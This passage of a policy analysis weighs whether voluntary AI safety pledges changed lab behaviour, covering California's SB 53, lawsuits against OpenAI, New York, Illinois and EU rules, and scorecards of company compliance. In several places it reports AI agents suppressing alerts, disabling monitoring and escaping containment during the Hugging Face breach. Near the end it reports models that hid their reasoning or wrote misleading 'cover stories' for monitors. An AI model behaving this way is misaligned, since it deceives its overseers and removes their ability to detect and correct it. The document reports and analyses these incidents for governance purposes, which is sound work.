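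The last category, which fits the events of 2026 better, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Whether this falls into the category depends on how much it raised the risk, and OpenAI makes the first judgement.

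Outsiders can't check whether a company reported an incident, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, starting in January 2027.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is small for a frontier lab. If a company earned $20 million by releasing a model two weeks early, a single fine would take back at most a twentieth of the gain. A public finding that the company had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine.

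### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

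OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

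The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. As of early December 2026, no finding or penalty had been made public, so the breach remains an allegation.

OpenAI's defence would probably work better against a charge of making a false statement than against a charge of ignoring its framework, because the good-faith exception covers only statements. A court deciding the second charge would have to settle what the framework meant. If judges accepted a company's later reading whenever the text was unclear, companies would be safest publishing vague frameworks.

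Companies can also limit their legal exposure by keeping legal and voluntary documents apart. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and able to go further. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document is harder to enforce under SB 53, although a false statement about catastrophic risk could still violate the law. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it.

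### What California still has to decide

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report defends this light approach. Ziosi and colleagues argue that governments may entrench bad policy if they write rules too early, but may leave people exposed if they wait too long. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies then check their claims.

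The checking is the weaker half so far. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services inspect labs or test models. The Attorney General can investigate, but usually does so after something has gone wrong. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to work out which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also want the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, which the narrow definition makes difficult.

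### When a safety promise becomes a deception case

California's first big case against a frontier lab relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on November 16, 2026. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

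The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

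OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singled out the company over a challenge that every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the disputed practices.

The state could also avoid SB 53's narrow definitions and low penalties by suing under the older Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each misled customer as a violation, the maximum penalty for misleading 400 customers would equal that for one breach of SB 53, and ChatGPT has millions of users in California. The state would first have to prove that the assurances were likely to deceive people.

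Private groups can use the same law. On November 12, four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in a San Francisco court, as the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out. They can't collect SB 53's penalties, but they can ask for an injunction if they show they lost money or property themselves. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff time to counter a threat to its mission.

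Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1 under its deceptive-practices law and other laws. It is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case is mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users, including children, and has less to do with the frontier safety pledges. But in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

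Deception law gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague safety claims, although specific ones are far more useful to everyone else. Courts generally dismiss broad boasts such as "we take safety seriously" as puffery, meaning talk too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. But a court can test a factual claim such as "we monitor every training run."

Securities law could soon matter more. When a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue it over an important false statement in the offering documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic was preparing to go public in September, and any safety claims in its offering documents would carry more legal risk than the same claims in a blog post.

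### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A lab that discovered a reportable incident on March 1 would have until March 4 to tell New York and until March 16 to tell California, so labs will probably follow New York's deadline for both reports.

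Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The accord's signatories promised to hire auditors a year earlier, but they can let the arrangement lapse, while companies covered by the Illinois law will need an audit every year.

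### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A code of practice, published that July, explains how providers can meet them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold.

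OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers were missing from the first list of signatories. (The 180 or more organisations that Xinhua mentions signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.)

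The legal duties apply whether or not a company signs the code. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, and regulators then focus on whether it is following it. Meta, which didn't sign, has to prove its compliance some other way and can expect more questions. The European Commission may also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

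The code comes closer than any American law to the companies' promise in Seoul to stop work on a model that is too dangerous. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable. They also agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. As under the Seoul promise, the company first judges which risks are acceptable, but a regulator can now challenge that judgement.

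The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the office can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to fix problems and have a model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to €600 million.

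The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By early December, it had apparently not fined any provider of a general-purpose model. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, who have to cover every advanced model on the European market (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). 高 quotes Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

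The table sets each law beside the pledges it most resembles.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Similar pledge | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Seoul frameworks, 2024; White House model reports, 2023 | Fines up to $1 million per violation |
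| **New York, RAISE Act** | January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Seoul frameworks, 2024 | A much shorter deadline for reports |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits | External auditors under the accord, 2026 | Audits continue whether or not the company wants them |
| **EU AI Act and its code** | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents | Seoul frameworks and promise to halt, 2024 | A regulator can examine, restrict or withdraw a model |

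### What remains voluntary

No American statute specifies in advance how dangerous a model may be before a frontier lab has to stop. California can enforce a promise to halt only if the company wrote one into its framework, and the company can remove it by publishing its reasons. The federal government held back models in June, but through a directive and a request aimed at particular companies.

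The laws also do little for cooperation between labs. None of the three state laws requires a lab to warn its competitors about a jailbreak or let them test its model. Incident reports go to governments, so labs still choose whether and how soon to publish near-misses. In the United States, outside audits remain voluntary until 2028, and so does the accord's board committee.

### The bills before Congress

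Three federal bills would turn more of these promises into duties. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original version, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

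The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. The bill would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before staff or customers used them. It would make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities, imposing by law the slower pace that labs can't safely agree on among themselves.

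Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it, although emergency orders to halt would be available almost immediately. California may move sooner. Its Attorney General and a state senator have introduced a bill with "speed limits" for AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Australia has also announced rules, after deciding in December 2025 to rely mainly on its existing laws.

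### Do pledges help or hinder legislation?

Lawmakers can learn from pledges what companies are able to do. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The legislature made that practice a legal requirement. The topics a framework must cover closely follow the Seoul commitments, and the law accepts system cards as the required reports. Labs could comply from the first day, which made it harder for them to call the law unworkable.

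The same history supports the opposite argument, that companies determine what the law requires by choosing what to promise. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most ambitious state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 lost a requirement for outside audits in the legislature, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. New York's legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases in 2025, but the governor had it removed in negotiations.

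Companies might have fought those provisions just as hard if they had never pledged anything, since industries lobby against costly rules even when they have no voluntary scheme to point to. But the pledges probably gave lawmakers a ready-made compromise, which made it easier to pass a modest law and reject an ambitious one.

The evidence that pledges delay law is weaker. SB 53 took effect about two and a half years after the first White House commitments, which is quick for a new field of regulation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the pledges, and the EU finished it after companies had started making them. Illinois passed a law requiring audits in July 2026, two months before the accord promised voluntary ones. In Washington, the accord may have briefly reduced the pressure for legislation, since Trump's adviser considered its goal achieved. But three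 much tougher bills followed within about ten weeks. Congress could still decide that the accord is enough.

A company's response to a bill that would enforce its own promise is a better guide to its intentions than the promise. Much of what California's SB 53 would require was already in the large labs' published policies. A State Assembly analysis of the bill lists Anthropic among its supporters. Two business groups opposed the bill, and three others, including the technology association TechNet, opposed it unless legislators amended it.

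## Whether the commitments changed what companies do

Labs could comply with much of California's SB 53 from its first day because they were already doing what it required. A company may likewise have made a voluntary commitment to do what it was already doing, so keeping it doesn't prove that the company's behaviour changed.

### Keeping a promise and changing course

A company complies with a commitment when it does what the commitment says, whatever the reason. The commitment's behavioural effect is the difference between what the company does and what it would have done without the commitment. If Lab A already spends four weeks red-teaming each model and promises to continue, it can comply fully without the promise changing anything. If Lab B does no red-teaming, promises four weeks and manages two, it has broken its promise, but the promise may have led to two weeks of testing.

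Nobody can observe what a lab would have done without its promise, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. A commitment probably had an effect if:

- the company changed its behaviour soon after making the promise;
- similar companies that made no such promise did not change;
- the change cost the company money, time or sales, since a company may do cheap things just for the publicity;
- no law, customer demand or earlier habit explains the change equally well.

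The comparison with companies that made no promise is the hardest, because almost every leading American lab has signed something. One exception is xAI, which never joined the White House commitments of 2023 and published Grok 4's model card six weeks late. Google, which had signed them, published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late. Signing doesn't seem to have made much difference in these cases, though two models are far too few to settle the question.

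### Sixteen companies and 480 scores

The most thorough check of compliance covers the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each. They used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analyses.

The companies' mean score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Average scores for the eight commitments varied even more than the companies' scores.

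| Commitment | Average score | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| **Marking AI-generated audio and images** | 92% | Companies that make neither passed automatically |
| **Public reports** | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do |
| **Research on risks to society** | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| **Sharing information** | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with government |
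| **Red-teaming** | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| **Society's greatest challenges** | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| **Rewards for reporting flaws** | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| **Security of model weights** | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as 17 percent in their abstract and 23 percent in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which they list among 11 companies with a score of zero but give full marks in their detailed table. Weight security has the lowest of the eight averages either way, because the other seven are all above 23 percent.

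### How a company earns a point

One of the 30 indicators covers the promise to limit model weight access to people whose jobs require it. A company gets the point if it has published evidence that it restricts access to the weights themselves, not just to data or code. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft got the point. Anthropic did not, because its safety framework discussed tools for managing access but didn't specifically say that they restricted access to the weights.

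Two researchers scored every case separately, and each gave a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent, and the whole team then discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises. For example, the companies promised to protect children but never said what would count as doing so.

Anthropic almost certainly limits who can reach its weights, which are among its most valuable possessions, so its zero means only that it had not shown this in public. Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure throughout, although the companies had promised to publish reports under only one of the eight commitments. They considered this fair because the promises were public and the companies say they support transparency. Giving companies the benefit of the doubt would also have let a company get a perfect score by publishing nothing.

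Some of the scores are too generous. Anthropic got four points for marking AI-generated audio and images because it made no models that produce them. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 80 to 77 percent. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues had to take the companies' statements as true. The scores therefore measure how much a company has documented, and its actual compliance could be higher or lower.

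### Why the Forum's members did better

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the six highest places, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, so it overstates any effect of membership on whether companies keep their promises. Membership could earn a company two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Those two points account for at most about 7 percentage points of the gap.

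Selection may well explain the rest. The Forum requires applicants to have a record of safety work, so it admits companies that would probably have scored well anyway. Its members are also large developers of advanced models, and the commitments, such as protecting unreleased model weights, suit them better than they suit a company that mostly builds products on other people's models.

The same problem affects the comparison between early and late signatories. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing business practices.

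The study can't show that the commitments caused anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 or from companies that didn't sign. It therefore can't separate the pledge's effect on the signatories' 53 percent score from what they would have done anyway. Its automated searches also covered actions since the beginning of 2023, so a company could get credit for something it did six months before it promised to do it.

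Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their progress six months after making a pledge and explain what they changed because of it. Anthropic already had a web page matching its actions to its commitments. Such a page helps outsiders check compliance, but they would also need dates and a description of earlier practice to judge whether the commitments changed what the company does.

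### Who published a Seoul framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to test because it had a deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, puts it at February 10, 2025. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen by the time METR counted the results in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its running list of what each company has published. The table combines METR's counts from March and December 2025 with later evidence.

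| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| **Finished framework by March 2025 (11)** | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| **Late (1)** | xAI, with a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August |
| **Partial (2)** | IBM, which summarised its existing practices; Samsung, which covered only AI that runs on its devices |
| **None by December 2025 (4)** | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute |
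| **None by June 2026 (2)** | Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

The number of companies with published safety frameworks hardly changed after the Seoul deadline. METR listed the same 12 companies in March and December 2025, and the only progress was that xAI finished its draft. xAI had promised in the draft to publish a final version within three months, but it took six. Mistral may have written a framework for European regulators, since it signed the EU code that requires one, but it had not published one 16 months after the deadline.

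Publishing a document also doesn't mean that a company has kept its whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, applied a stricter standard nine days after the deadline. It found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, had not met every part of the pledge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave the 12 published frameworks low marks, as described earlier, which suggests that lateness was not the only problem.

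The Seoul commitments still provide some of the best evidence that a pledge changed what companies do. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had no published framework when they signed in May 2024, and all three published one in February 2025, the month it was due. California had not yet passed SB 53, and the EU's duties for these models did not begin until that August. Without the pledge, it is hard to explain why three companies with different businesses would publish the same kind of document in the same month.

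The evidence that the pledge had an effect is weaker for the leading labs, because they had already published safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul announcement. Comparing signatories with non-signatories also provides little evidence. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign and had no framework by June 2026, but Zhipu signed and had none either. Writing a framework also takes little effort compared with changing how models are developed. The pledge seems to have led several companies to describe their safety rules, but it's much less clear that it changed how they built or released models.

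### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers company practices more broadly. In the Summer 2026 edition, the latest as of early December, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling very capable AI. The institute gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and surveyed the companies, five of which responded.

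The experts gave each company a letter grade in each area they reviewed, using a fixed standard, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each area, and then averaged the six areas.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
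|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| **Meta** | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| **Z.ai** | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| **xAI** | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| **DeepSeek** | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| **Mistral** | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

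Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and a slightly higher grade from one expert in one area could have made up the difference. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is much more reliable. Every company did badly on existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The index grades the quality of a company's practices, not whether the company keeps its commitments. A company that promised little and did all of it would still get a poor grade. Signing the Seoul commitments or the EU code can also raise a company's grade, so using the grades as proof that signatories behave better would be circular. One expert dismissed such signatures as "generic and used only as a reference".

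In 2023, OpenAI promised to work toward sharing information about dangers with governments. Nearly three years later, it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, according to the institute's summary of OpenAI's survey answer. California law already required some such reports by then. In its framework, Google DeepMind says only that it will "aim to" tell governments about a model that poses a serious, uncontrolled risk.

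The experts' views probably affected the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts are prominent critics of the industry and that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add the safeguards they need. That complaint is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published framework. The institute also had to assume that the companies' official reports were true.

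### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It would go to a new "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, which aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years. This pledge is a more useful test than most of whether commitments change what companies do, because labs compete for computing power and any chips the team was using could not be used for products.

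Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never gave it close to 20 percent.

In August 2024, Altman said that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This could be a bigger promise than the original, which covered only a share of the computing capacity OpenAI had in 2023. If that capacity grew tenfold, the original 20 percent would be only 2 percent of the new total. But "safety efforts" can include filters and monitoring that any company selling a chatbot needs, while the original promise was for research that OpenAI could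 have skipped without losing customers.

OpenAI has apparently never published figures that would show whether it kept either version of the pledge. The pledge set a number but no yearly schedule, and there were no public accounts, so even the staff it was meant to benefit could not easily prove a breach. The available evidence suggests that the pledge had much less effect than OpenAI promised, though it probably did help create the team, which existed for less than a year.

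### When a company held a model back

Companies lose sales when they delay or restrict a model, so these decisions are some of the best tests of whether the commitments had an effect. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon. It cited its own framework, in which it had promised since 2023 to add protections at that point. OpenAI also added stronger safeguards under its own framework that July, when it began treating ChatGPT agent as High risk in biology.

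These cases are good evidence that the commitments had an effect. The filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, no law required them at the time, and both companies named the rule they were following. The companies without frameworks did much less. The Future of Life Institute's experts found little or nothing to assess in DeepSeek's and Mistral's risk testing. Still, Anthropic was already worried about biological weapons when it wrote its framework, and it might have added the same filters without one.

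Other restrictions had different causes. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview although no written rule clearly required it. In 2022, before any of the pledges, it also held back an early version of Claude that was ready, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. A lab's habits and its leaders' beliefs can restrain it even without a commitment.

The restrictions of June 2026 don't count as voluntary restraint, because the companies were obeying the White House. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra are harder to classify. Its framework required them, but the Hugging Face breach had given the company strong reason to tighten its controls even without that requirement.

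Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involved a larger and clearer sacrifice. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. These limits come from its usage rules, not its safety framework, but the dispute shows that a company will sometimes accept a financial loss to keep a rule. Such a rule is also hard to check. When reporters asked Amodei about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the system had been used.

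### The cases sorted

The table sorts the main cases by outcome. Its last column estimates what it would cost a company to keep each promise in full.

| Outcome | Promise | What happened | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | Join a forum on safety standards (White House, 2023) | Four labs announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later | Low |
| **Kept** | Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | Eleven of 20 signatories had done so by March 2025 | Low |
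| **Kept** | Add safeguards to a model that might help with weapons (Anthropic, 2023) | Anthropic did so in May 2025, after loosening one security rule | Moderate |
| **Kept** | Limit military use of Claude (Anthropic) | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost a contract | High |
| **Kept late** | Publish a safety framework (xAI, 2024) | Final version came six months after the deadline | Low |
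| **Kept late** | Report on each major model (Google, 2023) | Gemini 2.5 Pro's card came 22 days after the first release | Low |
| **Weakened** | Pause if a model becomes too dangerous (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta) | All four loosened or removed earlier promises to pause alone | Very high |
| **Weakened** | Give 20 percent of computing power to alignment research (OpenAI, 2023) | Reported shortfall; OpenAI later widened the purpose to all safety work | High |
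| **Dropped** | Not to build AI for weapons (Google, 2018) | Google removed the promise in February 2025 | High |
| **Not kept so far** | Publish a safety framework (Mistral and Zhipu, 2024) | Neither had published one by June 2026 | Low |
| **Impossible to tell** | Protect unreleased model weights (White House, 2023) | Most signatories published no evidence | Moderate |
| **Impossible to tell** | Add special safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | OpenAI and its critics disagree about what the framework required | Moderate |
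| **Impossible to tell** | Stop if risks stay above the thresholds (Seoul, 2024) | No company has publicly said that a model reached this point | Very high |

Companies have mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice and have a worse record on those that required more. The clearest example is the promise to pause, which the institute's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". An important exception is Anthropic's limits on military use, which it kept despite the sacrifice involved. Mistral and Zhipu are exceptions of the opposite kind, because they failed to keep a promise that would have required very little of them.

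Frequent revisions make it harder to tell whether the commitments changed what companies do. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. A company can comply fully with every version and still end up far from what it first promised, so outsiders need to compare its conduct with the old text as well as the current one.

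### What best explains the record

One explanation, for which there is good evidence, is that pledges record what the leading labs already do. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House external red-teaming. The Frontier Model Forum's four founders announced it five days after promising to join such a body, so they must have been preparing it well before the promise. Compliance among these companies was high, but the pledges probably had little effect on what they did.

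Pledges might matter more to companies that are behind. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon wrote frameworks after Seoul, and the institute's experts noted that Meta had begun to engage with the most extreme risks. But a wide gap remained between the leaders and everyone else after the White House commitments. xAI's grade also fell in 2026, even though it had signed the Seoul commitments and finished its framework.

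According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess their models before release and red-team them. Chinese rules had already required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023, so the fact that a company assesses its models is little evidence that the pledge changed its behavior. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking, which goes beyond the usual content checks, but it has not published the results. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published frameworks, though they had not promised to.

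A pledge can also give critics and employees something to use against a company. British parliamentarians cited the Seoul commitments when they criticised Google over its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google published the card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Tegmark has an obvious interest in thinking so, but few companies took part at first and more than half now do. However, California passed SB 53 and the EU's duties took effect between the releases of Google's two cards, so the law may deserve much of the credit.

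The least flattering explanation is that pledges are mostly publicity. This fits the vaguest promises well. For example, none of the 16 White House signatories showed that it was helping citizens understand AI, which would have been cheap to do and easy to advertise. It explains less well why Anthropic and OpenAI added filters that slow their products and annoy some customers. A company that wanted only good publicity would also be unlikely to publish a higher estimate of its own catastrophic risk, as Anthropic did in August 2026.

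Each of these explanations can be true of some promises. The record best fits the view that pledges mostly describe what the leading companies already do, lead other companies to adopt some of the same paperwork, and occasionally help insiders or critics push for more. There is little evidence that a pledge alone can make a company accept a large loss.

### What employees fear now

The commitments may soon face a harder test. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on November 24 that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover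 story" for the people monitoring them.

The employees disagree about what to do. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several people with direct knowledge of the issue feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Such a delay would be a real sacrifice, but Anthropic did not name the model or say how long the delay lasted, so outsiders can't tell how large the sacrifice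 was or whether a written commitment led to it.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how common these fears are among thousands of employees. But the sources see evidence that outsiders can't, and many of them own shares that could lose value if releases slow down, so they have little financial reason to exaggerate.

If they are right, a company could keep most of its promises about public releases by never releasing the model. The Seoul commitments also cover development, so withholding the model would not be enough to meet them. Anthropic's statement that it "may" hold back is weaker than both the Seoul commitments and the general promise to pause that it gave up in February.

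The White House accord offers an easier test at the end of December, the deadline for its signatories to hire auditors. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, but they face much the same customers and state laws as the six companies that did. If all six hire auditors and neither Microsoft nor Amazon does, that will be fairly good evidence that the accord, or the government pressure behind it, changed what the signatories did.
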